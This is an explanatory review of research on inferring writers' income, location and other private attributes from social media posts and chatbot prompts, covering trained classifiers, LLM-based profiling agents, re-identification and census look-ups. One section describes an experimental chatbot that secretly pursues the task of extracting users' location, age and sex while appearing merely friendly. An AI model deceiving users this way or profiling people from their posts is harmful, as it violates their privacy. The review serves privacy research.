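The researchers recruited American Facebook users through a survey company. The users reported their total income for 2014 and shared their status updates and the pages they had liked. After excluding people who failed an attention check or had written too little, the researchers had 2,623 participants, with an average of 18,377 words of status updates each. This group was somewhat poorer than the American population.

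Their model predicted income from the status updates with a correlation of 0.41, which is an R² of about 0.17. Adding the likes raised the correlation to 0.43. The R² for text is less than half what Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues got from word clusters. The studies differ in many ways, including the website and the country, but some of the drop is to be expected when a model predicts a person's actual income instead of the average for their job.

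Even so, the status updates predicted income about as well as age, gender, ethnicity, education, industry and ZIP code combined, which gave a correlation of 0.42. People with higher incomes wrote more about flights, beaches and shopping. People with lower incomes swore more and used more abbreviations, such as "idk", and phrases about themselves, such as "I need".

High earners also used more phrases about the future, such as "looking forward to". This fits other researchers' findings, reported by Aletras and Chamberlain, of a correlation of 0.51 with occupation-based income using only the "temporal orientation" of tweets, meaning how much they refer to the past, present or future.

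Matz and colleagues concluded that their model could distinguish very low incomes from very high ones, but could not tell $70,000 from $75,000. They thought this was accurate enough for targeting advertisements but not for negotiating a salary.

### Guessing the income of a writer's neighbourhood

Levy Abitbol, Karsai and Fleury (2019), in *Location, Occupation, and Semantics based Socioeconomic Status Inference on Twitter*, came closest to testing whether a person's posts reveal the income of their neighbourhood. They started with 1.3 million French-speaking Twitter users and kept those with enough location-tagged tweets to estimate a home. They dropped users who seemed to travel faster than 130 km/h, the French speed limit, and treated each remaining user's most frequent location as home. To check these locations, they measured when people there tweeted the word "dormir" (to sleep) and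 found a peak at about 10 pm.

The researchers labelled each of 32,053 Twitter users with the median income of the surrounding IRIS, a French census area of about 2,000 people, and divided the users into a poorer and a richer group at the average. They then trained a model on up to 3,200 recent tweets per person. Its inputs were counts of common words and phrases, 100 word clusters, profile text, and figures such as follower count.

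They repeated the exercise with two other labels. For 4,140 people who had linked to their LinkedIn page, they used the typical salary for the job listed there. For 1,000 home locations, architects rated each area's social status from 1 to 9 using satellite and Google Street View images.

| Label | Users or locations | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Typical salary for the job on LinkedIn | 4,140 | 0.80 |
| Median income of the home census area | 32,053 | 0.70 |
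| Architects' rating of the home's surroundings | 1,000 | 0.61 |

Random guessing would score 0.5. The model did better on jobs than on neighbourhoods, as one would expect if people's words reveal their work more directly than their address. But people who advertise their LinkedIn page on Twitter probably tweet about work often, so the method might do worse on other users.

The score for the architects' ratings may be low because the architects disagreed with each other, and a model cannot predict inconsistent labels well. When two architects rated the same places, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.169, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

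With the census labels, the model's precision was 0.652 for "poorer" and 0.628 for "richer", meaning that about 65% of its "poorer" guesses and 63% of its "richer" guesses were correct. More than a third of the people it placed in each group belonged in the other.

Those figures match a test with equal numbers of richer and poorer users, although 54% of the full sample was in the poorer group. The model correctly identified 59.6% of poorer users and 68.2% of richer ones. At those rates, about 31% of its "poorer" predictions and 41% of its "richer" predictions would be wrong in the full sample. Overall, it would be right about 64% of the time, compared with 54% for always answering "poorer".

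The model learned something about people's neighbourhoods, but it needed a long posting history and still did only moderately better than always giving the same answer. Some of what it learned may have been geography, because Levy Abitbol and colleagues don't report removing place names from the tweets or profiles. Neighbourhood income is much easier to predict for a user who often names an expensive district. Adding information about which users mentioned each other did not improve the results.

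### Chatbot prompts

*The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) surveyed 1,000 people in Britain and the United States and collected 6,482 prompts they had given to chatbots. Participants placed themselves on a 10-step ladder of social position, which the paper divided into lower class (steps 1 to 3), middle class (4 to 7) and upper class (8 to 10). The ladder measures how people see their own position, which may differ from what their income would suggest.

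Upper-class participants wrote shorter prompts, averaging 18.4 words compared with 27.0 for lower-class participants. Their language was also slightly more abstract, as Bernstein's theory predicts. On a concreteness scale from 1 to 5, the average word scored 2.57 in upper-class prompts and 2.66 in lower-class ones. Lower-class participants greeted and thanked the chatbot more often, but that difference could have been due to chance.

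The topics of the prompts look more revealing, because some participants came close to stating their situation. Lower-class participants asked how to reduce their debts, while upper-class participants asked how long to invest for. One person wanted a cover letter for a restaurant job, and another wanted advice on managing a team.

To see whether a program could tell the classes apart, Bassignana and colleagues trained a simple classifier that only used which words a prompt contained. It got a macro-F1 of 39.25, against a baseline of 25.02. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of a class's members that the classifier finds:

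F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average F1 over the three classes, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The baseline always predicts "middle", so its F1 is zero for the other two classes.

That makes the baseline easy to beat. A program that ignored the prompts and guessed at random, choosing each class as often as it occurs in the data, would have precision, recall and F1 of about 20% on a class that makes up 20% of the data. The three classes' shares add up to 100%, so its average F1 would be about 33%. The classifier scored only about six points higher.

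The classifier may also have had an advantage if each person's prompts were split between the training and test data, because it could sometimes have recognised that person's habits. Participants gave between six and seven prompts each on average, and the researchers say they split the data at random but don't mention whether they kept each person's prompts together. But the classifier was a very basic program that apparently worked from one short prompt at a time. A chatbot company has whole conversations, and language models can make guesses without this kind of training.

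### Why many neighbours are easier than one writer

A signal that is very faint in single posts can become strong when many posts are averaged. Suppose a program scores each post by how closely its wording resembles that of rich neighbourhoods, and that neighbourhood income accounts for a share ρ of the variation in these scores. The remaining share, 1 − ρ, comes from everything else, such as the post's subject and the writer's mood and habits.

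Now average n independent posts from the same neighbourhood. The part due to income is the same in every post, so averaging does not reduce it. The rest varies from post to post, and averaging divides its variance by n. The share of the variation in the averages that income accounts for is therefore

ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.015, one post gives an expected R² of only 0.015, while averaging 34 posts gives 0.34 and averaging 106 gives 0.62. Using text alone, Iqbal and colleagues obtained an R² of 0.35 in the United States, with about 34 posts per neighbourhood, and 0.59 in Britain, with about 106.

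This illustration shows how a model could predict a neighbourhood's income fairly well from posts that individually reveal almost nothing, but it does not prove that averaging explains their results. Nobody measured ρ, and 0.015 is a value that fits. Some neighbourhoods had far more posts than others, some members posted repeatedly, and the model used hundreds of numbers per post instead of a single score.

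Reading more posts by one person improves an income estimate less than reading posts by more people in a neighbourhood, because each person has lasting habits. A porter who loves opera will keep mentioning it, so he will still look richer than he is after a thousand posts. In a neighbourhood average, a neighbour who posts about wrestling may offset that error.

The formula can include this. Let q be the share of the variation in single posts that comes from writers' lasting habits unrelated to neighbourhood income. For n posts by one person, only the remaining variation shrinks:

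ρ / (ρ + q + (1 − ρ − q)/n)

Suppose q is 0.045, three times ρ. This number is also invented.

| Number of posts | Each by a different neighbour | All by one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 34 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 106 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.25 |

The last column can never exceed 0.015/0.060 = 0.25, however many posts one person writes. The real limit depends on how large the effect of people's habits is compared with the income signal, and a better model could raise it by using signs that depend less on personal taste. The first column is too optimistic for large numbers of posts, because neighbourhoods have lasting habits too. For example, a neighbourhood with an unusually active gardening club will keep producing posts about gardening.

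### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from a pattern among groups. Statisticians use "ecological" to describe data about groups or areas.

A pattern among areas can be much stronger than the same pattern among people, and can even run in the opposite direction within each area. Take three invented neighbourhoods with two residents each:

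| Neighbourhood | Residents' incomes (thousands) | Swear words per 100 posts | Average income | Average swearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 and 40 | 8 and 10 | 30 | 9 |
| B | 40 and 60 | 5 and 7 | 50 | 6 |
| C | 60 and 80 | 2 and 4 | 70 | 3 |

Across the neighbourhood averages, the correlation between income and swearing is −1, so swearing predicts a neighbourhood's income perfectly. Across the six people, the correlation is only −0.59. Within every neighbourhood, the richer resident swears more, so anyone who used the neighbourhood pattern to guess which of two residents of the same neighbourhood was richer would be wrong every time.

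Levy Abitbol and colleagues labelled users with the median income of their census area, which is a fair way to test whether tweets reveal the area's income. It would be a mistake to read the AUC of 0.70 as accuracy about users' own incomes, but the researchers encourage this by describing their task as inferring the socioeconomic status of individuals. Labels based on occupation create the same problem, since the average income of hairdressers describes the group and not each hairdresser.

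In the Facebook study, Matz and colleagues knew both the participants' own incomes and the incomes of their ZIP code areas. The two had a correlation of only 0.21, so area income explained about 4% of the variation in personal income. The correlation would probably be higher for smaller areas, and also for household income, since a rich household can include somebody who earns nothing. But for these participants, the correct income of their ZIP code area revealed much less about what they earned than their own status updates did.

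## What language models infer from posts without special training

Every trained model described so far needed examples with known answers, and collecting them was much of the work. Predicting education as well, or working in another language, required more examples.

A general-purpose language model makes special training unnecessary. An attacker (privacy researchers' term for anyone trying to learn what a writer has not disclosed) needs only the posts and access to a model. A short program joins an account's posts into one text and adds a fixed instruction listing the attributes to infer. The model returns its guesses, often ranked and with reasons, and the program stores them and moves on to the next account. For income, the model usually chooses from a short list of levels instead of naming a sum.

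### What the model already knows

Language models learn much of the necessary knowledge, such as what nurses earn or which cities have trams, from their training text. Staab and colleagues measured this in two side experiments.

The first test used records from the US Census Bureau's main household survey. GPT-4 had to predict the income of each of 1,000 foreign-born New York residents from a code for their area and their occupation, marital status, citizenship and sex. It did almost as well as a conventional classifier trained on about 100,000 such records. GPT-4 could therefore estimate income fairly well from facts like these, and an attacker would only need posts that reveal some of them.

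In the second experiment, GPT-4 guessed the gender of 1,900 authors from 100 tweets each and was right for 90.2% of them. The best entry in a 2018 competition on the same task scored 82.2% after training on 3,000 labelled authors. The two tests used different authors, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

### 520 Reddit accounts

For their main experiment, Staab and colleagues used 5,814 comments from 520 random Reddit accounts, posted between 2012 and early 2016. They used only forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves. Most accounts had less than 4,000 characters of text, far less than the average of 2,080 tweets per person that Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues had.

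The researchers read the comments and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes of the writers. They rated their certainty and the difficulty of each inference from 1 to 5. They could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest inferences, while the models saw only the text. The researchers then scored nine models against the 1,066 inferences they had rated at least "quite certain". The answers treated as correct were therefore the researchers' own conclusions, which no user had confirmed.

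GPT-4 did best, with a top-1 accuracy of 85.5%, rising to 95.2% with three guesses.

| Attribute | Labels scored | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

The overall figure is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 infers income, because fewer than 4% of the labels were for income. Almost half were for sex or location. GPT-4 would still have scored 83% overall if it had got every income wrong.

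The income score is imprecise because it is based on 40 people. GPT-4 was right about 25 of them, which is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 47% to 76%. When allowed two guesses, it was right for 87%. Some of its errors were near misses, because it tended to answer "low income", meaning under 30,000, for people the researchers had labelled as having no income.

Those 40 people's incomes were also unusually easy to infer from their posts. The researchers had found signs of income in only 53 of the 520 accounts, and were too unsure of 13 of those to use them. The other 92% of accounts had no income label, so the researchers could not score guesses about them.

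Staab and colleagues did not publish the real comments but wrote imitations to illustrate the inferences. One writer remembers watching the 1969 moon landing in first grade, which gives a birth year of about 1963. Another mentions fare zones and a discount ticket for travelling near Stanley Park, which is in Vancouver. Like the "hook turn" that pointed to Melbourne, these clues depend on knowing facts about the world and have little to do with writing style.

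A third writer complains that colleagues with a higher degree now earn more because of a fixed salary table, even though they started teaching later. Staab et al. gave this as an example of a clue to education. It would also help in estimating income, since anyone who worked out the country could look for the pay scale.

GPT-4 did better on inferences of difficulty 4 than on those of difficulty 3. Level 4 inferences had often required the researchers to use a search engine, for example to look up a local drink, but had required little reasoning. A model that has already learned such facts can make these inferences more easily than a human reader can.

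Larger models were more accurate. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% overall and the largest 66%. To check whether the models had memorized the accounts from their training data, the researchers gave them the beginnings of 720 comments and asked for the rest. The models could complete only a few well-known jokes, links and similar passages. The researchers could not run this check on Anthropic's models.

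### A chatbot that asks the questions

An attacker who runs a chatbot can draw personal details out of users instead of relying on what they happen to post. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 the public task of being an engaging conversation partner and the hidden task of finding out the user's location, age and sex. After each user message, the chatbot recorded its inferences where the user couldn't see them and planned a harmless-sounding reply that might draw out more.

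Testing the chatbot on real people would have been unethical, so GPT-4 also played the users, 20 invented people, with instructions not to reveal their private facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time (60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex).

These scores are much lower than those on Reddit, although Staab and colleagues call them similar. For sex, accuracy was 67.9%, compared with about 50% for guessing and 97.8% for GPT-4 on real accounts. The simulated users were told not to reveal personal details. Most people chatting about their day have no such instruction, so a real chatbot might learn more. But real people can also get bored or suspicious and leave. The experiment didn't include income, although a chatbot could steer a conversation towards rent or work just as easily.

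### A benchmark of invented people

Researchers who study these inferences can't easily share their data, because publishing real accounts with their owners' inferred attributes would violate privacy. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces SynthPAI, a dataset of comments from invented people, which anyone can use.

GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles, each covering the same eight attributes and describing how the person writes. Language models then played these characters in 103 simulated Reddit discussions, with instructions to write comments that reflected the character without stating the private facts. This produced 7,823 comments, about 26 per profile. When 40 volunteers tried to tell these comments from real Reddit ones, they were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than guessing.

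Yukhymenko and colleagues tested 18 models on SynthPAI. GPT-4 again came first, with 76% overall, 80.0% for location and 66.7% for income. The researchers attribute the lower overall score than in tests on real people's posts to real people sometimes stating their age or income outright, which the invented people were told not to do.

SynthPAI has the advantage of known correct answers, which come from the profiles. But Yukhymenko and colleagues kept an answer only if a human reviewer had worked it out correctly from the comments, which left 1,110 of a possible 2,400. GPT-4's score of 66.7% on income therefore covers only people whose income a reviewer had already guessed correctly, and it would presumably do worse on everybody else.

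Income may also be easier to infer from the characters' posts than from real people's. GPT-4 generated both the characters' jobs and their incomes, so the benchmark partly tests whether a model's estimates of what jobs pay match GPT-4's. Bassignana and colleagues also found that language models exaggerate some of the differences between how richer and poorer people write, so a model playing a poor character could leave clearer signs of poverty than a poor person would.

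### Splitting the work among agents

A direct query gives the model all the posts at once. Du, Li and colleagues argue in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2026) that this misses details when an account has hundreds of posts and most reveal nothing. Their system, AutoProfiler, divides the work among four agents, which are copies of a language model with different instructions.

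One agent decides what to do next. A second downloads the account's posts in batches of ten, and a third looks for personal details in them. For each detail, it records a value, the evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5. A fourth merges new findings into the profile and settles contradictions. The cycle repeats until no posts are left.

Du and colleagues compared AutoProfiler with a direct query on SynthPAI, using six models for each.

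| Model | Income, direct query | Income, AutoProfiler | Location, direct query |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.7% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3 | 64.5% | 68.9% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 51.1% | 71.1% | 66.3% |
| Qwen 2 | 40.0% | 52.0% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3 | 46.7% | 50.0% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5 | 68.4% | 78.9% | 84.5% |

A conventional tool for detecting personal information in text scored only 26.2% on income and 29.5% on location. The language models were clearly doing more than finding facts the characters had stated.

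With every model, a direct query scored lower on income than on location, and AutoProfiler raised the income score. The improvements probably come from very few people. Several of the percentages match whole numbers out of 45, such as 66.7% (30/45) and 75.6% (34/45), which suggests that the benchmark has about 45 income answers. If so, AutoProfiler's gain with GPT-4 amounts to four people. Other scores in the table, including both of GPT-5's, don't fit a total of 45, so Du and colleagues may not have scored every model on the same set.

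In a test of the effect of irrelevant material, replacing a tenth of each person's comments with somebody else's lowered AutoProfiler's income score with GPT-4 only from 75.6% to 74.5%.

The researchers also ran AutoProfiler on 250 real, very active Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each. It produced about 86 details per person, of which roughly five (5.5%) concerned finances. Two of the researchers read the evidence for 1,000 of these details and agreed with every one that AutoProfiler had rated 4 or 5 for confidence. They had no independent facts about the users, so their agreement shows only that human readers drew the same conclusions from the same posts.

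Profiles this detailed can lead to re-identification. Du and colleagues picked the ten users whose details seemed most identifying and entered those details into LinkedIn's search filters. Each search returned fewer than five candidates, and one returned a single match based on location, occupation, education and gender. Because the researchers chose easy cases, the result doesn't show how many ordinary users an attacker could identify.

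### What a profile costs

Staab and colleagues spent about 112 hours labelling their 520 accounts, or 13 minutes per account. GPT-4 needed 5 to 20 seconds per account, which makes it roughly 40 to 155 times as fast. They estimate that it is 240 times as fast, at a hundredth of the cost, because they assume one person runs many queries at once. At that rate the whole job would take 28 minutes.

AutoProfiler takes longer because its agents pass information to each other. Using GPT-4, it took about 30 seconds and $0.59 to profile a Twitter user with about 120 tweets. Du and colleagues estimate that a person would need about an hour, and that AutoProfiler is 120 times faster and 50 times cheaper, which implies that the person would charge about $30. Profiling ten thousand such users with AutoProfiler would cost about $5,900.

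These comparisons are with human readers. Older classifiers also cost very little per account once trained. Compared with them, a language model saves labelled data and expertise, and the saving is greatest for an attacker who wants to infer many attributes or target only a few people.

### Whether the extra machinery helps

The attacker may not need agents. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) compared three methods on SynthPAI, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o. A direct query was right 88.7% of the time, AutoProfiler 88.3%, and their own system, GraphProfiler, 86.7%. They describe GraphProfiler as "competitive" on income.

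These overall scores are much higher than the 76% that Yukhymenko and colleagues reported for GPT-4, but only part of the difference comes from better models. Khan and colleagues used a smaller set of 700 answers and scored more generously. For example, they counted a guess as correct if it named the right country, even when the answer was a city.

They also tried the three methods on 208 real Reddit users, who had written 93,591 comments, about 450 each. They took each user's age and sex from labels that users had attached to their own names. AutoProfiler failed to finish for 64 people, mostly those with the longest histories. The direct query failed for seven, whose comments were too long for GPT-4o to process at once. Among the 143 people for whom all three methods gave answers, the direct query was right 94.8% of the time, GraphProfiler 85.3% and AutoProfiler 82.2%.

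This conflicts with Du and colleagues' claim that giving a model all the posts works badly. The two teams used different models and scoring rules, and Khan and colleagues did not test income on real users, so agents may still help with income. But for age and sex, giving the model all the posts worked best, and it also requires the least skill. Its main weakness was the limit on how much text GPT-4o could take in, which matters less with models that accept longer inputs.

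### Which posts give the writer away

GraphProfiler is designed to show which posts led to a guess. A language model reads each post separately and notes any possible clues about the writer, such as "part-time work" or "limited income". Each note links to its source post. The program connects related notes into a network, then retrieves the relevant part for each attribute. The model bases its guess on those notes and must cite the ones it used, so the program can trace the guess back to particular posts.

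One of the invented SynthPAI users jokes about counting every yuan spent on essentials, mentions juggling a job and college, and remarks that hobbies cost money. None of these posts gives the user's income, but GraphProfiler inferred from the three together that it was low.

For the real Reddit users, the median share of posts cited was 2.6% for a guess about age and 3.1% for a guess about sex. For somebody with 450 comments, that is 12 to 14 of them. Khan and colleagues say that cited posts were also a small part of the history on SynthPAI, but they have no figures for income on real accounts.

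To check the citations, two people judged whether each of 100 sets of posts supported GraphProfiler's guess, without knowing whether GraphProfiler had cited the posts or a program had picked them at random. They said yes in 85% of judgements for cited sets and 33% for random ones. Khan and colleagues then gave GPT-4o only the cited posts from the real accounts. It inferred the attribute correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random posts. A coin toss would get half the answers on sex right, so with random posts the model must usually have given no usable answer.

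Clues therefore seem to be concentrated in a few posts, and most posts add little to any one guess. The trained model described earlier averages a faint signal from every post. A language model can instead base its guess on a single remark about a salary table among a hundred comments about football.

Posts outside the cited 3% can also reveal information about the writer. GraphProfiler shows the model only the notes it retrieves, so the model can't cite clues that appear elsewhere. The model also gave far fewer correct answers from the cited posts alone than from the full history. People repeat themselves, and when Khan and colleagues deleted the cited posts, the model could often make the same guess from others.

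### Newer models and neighbourhood income

The newest model in these experiments is the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and companies have released stronger ones since. Current models can probably infer more than the published scores suggest, though how much more is hard to predict for income. With a direct query, the income score on SynthPAI rose only from 66.7% with GPT-4 to 68.4% with GPT-5, while the location score rose from 80.0% to 84.5%. Even those small gains may be partly artificial, because SynthPAI and its answers have been public since 2024 and may have been in GPT-5's training data.

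None of these experiments asked a model for neighbourhood income. They tested personal income in broad levels, which are hard to compare with a census figure. GraphProfiler's instructions, for example, describe "low" and "high" incomes through jobs, spending and lifestyle, without amounts. The ratings of Leeds and Bradford by Comber and colleagues came closer because they concerned small areas, but they did not include income.

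A researcher could test a language model directly on the French tweets that Levy Abitbol and colleagues have already labelled with census incomes. The researcher would ask the model how likely each user is to live in one of the richer areas, then compare the result with the AUC of 0.70 that the team's trained model achieved. Repeating the test with place names removed would show how much of the result came from recognising where people live.

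## From a guessed location to a neighbourhood's income

The look-up route, which goes from place clues to a published income figure, works even for a model that has learned nothing about how rich and poor people write. Take another invented post:

> Third time this week the 6 has just sat there outside Cypress Avenue. I could have walked home from there, and next time I will.

Cypress Avenue is a stop on the 6, a New York subway train, in the South Bronx. The writer could walk home from there, so probably lives in or near ZIP code 10454. Table B19013 of the U.S. Census Bureau's main household survey lists median household income by area. Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, took figures from that table and gives $24,086 for 10454, against a national median of $80,610.

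Nothing in the post suggests poverty, and the method doesn't depend on such clues. A surgeon and a cleaner who lived on the same street and complained about the same train would get the same estimate.

A look-up can be wrong by a factor of six, which is rare for a trained regression because it tends to predict something near the average when it has little evidence. The 6 train also runs under the Upper East Side of Manhattan, where the median income in ZIP code 10021 is $158,677, so a reader who noticed the train but not the station could easily pick the wrong end of the line.

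A post may also mention a place where the writer doesn't live. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026) distinguishes a user's general location from the location of the event a post describes. The hospital worker in the first section mentioned London Bridge because she worked there, so the income of people living near the station would be weak evidence of the income in her own neighbourhood.

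### How precisely text gives a location

A "correct location" can be as broad as a country or as narrow as a street. For example, GPT-4 identified the locations of Reddit users with 86% accuracy in a test where the right answer could be a city such as Melbourne.

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Your Posts Reveal*, tried to score this difference. They invented 50 social media users, with captions and photos, and graded location guesses by whether they reached the level of country, province, city, district or address. They also measured plain accuracy, which counts a guess that is right at any level as a success. Removing the part of their system that checked evidence raised plain accuracy across all attributes but lowered the score that rewarded precise and sensitive guesses, so accuracy can improve while the guesses become less revealing.

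Much of the research on locating writers places them only within areas far larger than a neighbourhood. *Geo-Semantic-Parsing* (2025) describes older methods that looked for "location indicative words" or assumed that people live near their online friends. One of them produced only a ranked list of possible home countries. Savarro, Zago and Zoia (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Geolocate Linguistic Variations in Social Media Posts*, trained language models to locate Italian tweets by their regional linguistic features. Dialect can reveal a writer's region without any place name, but rich and poor districts of the same city may share a dialect.

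Two recent projects had plenty of text but located people no more precisely than by state. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a collection of 527 million Reddit posts, gives estimated home locations by state within the United States and by broad world region elsewhere. *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026) covers 190,445 users of the social network Truth Social. Its researchers worked at state level because most accounts lacked enough information to identify a county, and even then they could locate only 34% of users. They located 52,918 people from profile information and only 369 from phrases in posts. The figure of 369 understates what posts reveal because it excludes anyone already located from a profile.

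Language models do better than older tools when a text describes a place in detail. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (2025) tested them on 43 written descriptions of land. OpenAI's o3 was off by 23 km on average, compared with 71 km for an analyst using mapping software and 79 km for an older program that looks for place names. Combining five answers from o3 cut the average error to 19 km and put 35% of guesses within 10 km.

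Old land grants are an odd test for this purpose, and a post that names a subway station is much easier to place. But the distances are still useful for comparison. The two New York ZIP codes above are about 6 km apart, so even a guess accurate to within 10 km could place a writer in the wrong one, and their median incomes are $24,086 and $158,677.

### What knowing the city is worth

Correctly guessing a writer's city still leaves many possible neighbourhoods. *Urban functional knowledge transfer through global representations amid uneven data* (2026), for example, uses 791 census tracts in Chicago, 1,099 in Los Angeles and 2,198 in New York.

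Someone who knows only the city can do no better, in terms of squared error, than to guess the average income of its neighbourhoods. That guess captures differences between cities and misses all the differences within them. The highest possible R² is therefore

R² = variation between cities / (variation between cities + variation within cities)

Wong's census figures, shown here in thousands of dollars, cover a richer and a poorer ZIP code in each of six places. They are enough for a small worked example.

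| Place | Richer ZIP code | Poorer ZIP code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 158.7 | 24.1 | 91.4 |
| Houston | 229.3 | 39.2 | 134.2 |
| Bay Area | 242.0 | 52.0 | 147.0 |
| Chicago | 125.7 | 34.0 | 79.9 |
| Philadelphia | 99.6 | 31.0 | 65.3 |
| Washington | 141.0 | 58.3 | 99.6 |

The calculation treats the Bay Area pair, Palo Alto and East Oakland, as one city. In thousands of dollars, the average of all twelve incomes is 102.9, and their squared distances from it add up to about 65,200. Replacing each income with its city's average reduces that sum to about 10,000, so the ceiling is 10,000/65,200, or 0.15. A reader who correctly placed a writer in New York would guess the city's average, $91,400, and be wrong by about $67,000 in either ZIP code.

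The ceiling of 0.15 is probably too low for ordinary neighbourhoods, because Wong chose pairs with large income gaps. If every gap were half as wide and the averages stayed the same, the ceiling would be 0.42. A reliable national figure would need the incomes of all neighbourhoods, not just twelve picked from the extremes.

### What a school, a bus line or a park adds

A second clue helps only if it separates richer areas from poorer ones. "The 6 was late again" doesn't separate the two New York ZIP codes, because the train serves both. A bus line that crosses a whole city has the same problem. A primary school that takes local children can show which area the writer lives in, but a selective high school may draw pupils from every borough. A small playground is a better clue than a big central park because most of the playground's visitors live nearby.

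Most clues are uncertain. Suppose one suggests the Upper East Side and is right 75% of the time. The best guess is then a weighted average, 0.75 × 158.7 + 0.25 × 24.1 = 125.0 thousand. If clues like this were available in all six places, each pointing to the right ZIP code with probability p, the ceiling would become

R² = B + (2p − 1)² × (1 − B)

where B is the 0.15 that comes from knowing the city. The formula assumes that the richer and poorer ZIP codes are equally likely before the clue.

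| What the reader has | R² with a weighted average | R² when copying the likelier area's figure |
|---|---|---|
| City only | 0.15 | – |
| City and a clue that is right 75% of the time | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| City and a clue that is right 90% of the time | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Exact ZIP code | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column describes the obvious look-up method, which is to pick the most likely place and copy its income. When the clue is right three times out of four, this method does no better than using the city average, because occasional huge errors cancel out the gains. A careful reader, or a model that accounts for its uncertainty, would estimate income more accurately from the same post.

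Real cities have hundreds of candidate areas instead of two, which makes the exact one harder to find. But adjoining areas often have similar incomes, and then mistaking one for the other adds little error to the income estimate.

### What models know about area incomes

A language model might estimate a neighbourhood's income from memory, without using a census table. In a side experiment in *Latent Feature Mining for Predictive Model Enhancement with Large Language Models*, Li, Shi and Ward (2024) asked GPT-4 about income, poverty, education and employment for 50 ZIP codes. They reported 33 correct answers, 17 wrong ones and 5 with no usable information. These counts add up to 55, not 50, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong.

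They marked an answer correct if its overall conclusion was right, even when its figures were wrong. GPT-4 got credit for writing that incomes in part of downtown Boston might exceed $100,000. It put the median household income in the town of Cicero, Indiana, at $200,000 and attributed this to a boom in technology startups. The census figure was $72,280.

A model can also have learned more than its written answers show. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, asked open models for statistics about 3,142 American counties, including income per person. The models recalled many county populations exactly, but for the other statistics the researchers plotted, the answers clustered on a few values. The researchers then fitted a regression to the models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. On most statistics, the regression ranked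 counties more accurately than the written answers did.

The test was fair because the regression's training data included no counties from the states used for testing. The regression often needed only a few dozen known values. But it requires access to a model's internals, which companies usually don't give for their best models. A county is also much larger than a neighbourhood.

In *Enhancing the Socioeconomic Understanding of Foundation Models with Urban Mobility*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models could estimate income at the neighbourhood level. They gave the models the coordinates of census block groups in three cities, along with the names and types of places inside them, such as a barber's shop and a doughnut chain. The models rated each area's income from 0 to 9.9. GPT-5.4's ranking of areas correlated with the census ranking at 0.36 in Boston, 0.41 in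 New York and 0.54 in Chicago. GPT-4.1's correlations were slightly lower in all three cities.

Adding a summary of where residents travelled raised GPT-5.4's scores to between 0.42 and 0.56. Those guesses placed the broad rich and poor districts correctly but gave neighbouring block groups similar values even where their real incomes differed. GPT-5.4 may have used the shops as well as memorised information, so the scores could overstate how well it would guess income from an address alone.

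A model's poor recall of neighbourhood incomes does little to protect privacy when the figures are in a public table, because a model with web search can look them up, and so can its user. Recall matters more where no such table exists. *Mapping Socio-Economic Divides with Urban Mobility Data* (2025) used a language model to estimate 2016 neighbourhood house prices at 1,880 locations in Shanghai, and checked 50 of the estimates against property reports and news articles.

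Models can also act on an area's income without being asked about it. In Wong's main experiment, three models received the same description of a worrying headache, followed by a ZIP code. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended the emergency room in 75.1% of cases for the poorer ZIP codes and 63.7% for the richer ones, and the poorer ZIP code had the higher rate in all six pairs. None of its 2,100 explanations mentioned income or location. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini showed no reliable difference. Wong did not control for other features of the ZIP codes, such as racial composition, so Gemini may have been responding to something other than income.

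### Neighbourhoods that models know less about

Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked five models to recommend restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of five American cities. On average, 31.1% of the recommended restaurants did not match any real local one. The models invented more restaurants in neighbourhoods with fewer visitors, fewer online reviews and fewer graduates. Newer models invented fewer, but GPT-6 Luna's rate was still 24.3%, and web search clearly improved it in only two of the five cities.

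Among neighbourhoods that were otherwise alike, models invented more restaurants in those with higher incomes, so low income does not by itself mean that models know less about an area. Chen and colleagues suggest that affluent areas may have more small, local places with little presence online. The poor areas most at risk of bad guesses are therefore probably those that few people visit or write about.

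A model's knowledge of restaurants is only a rough guide to its knowledge of incomes or landmarks. Still, a model cannot locate a writer from corner shops that are missing from its training data, which would give residents some accidental privacy. If it guesses an income anyway, it may base the guess on the surrounding district. The smoothing that Guo and colleagues found would make a poor pocket of a rich district look better off than it is. Once the place is known, looking up the census figure avoids this problem.

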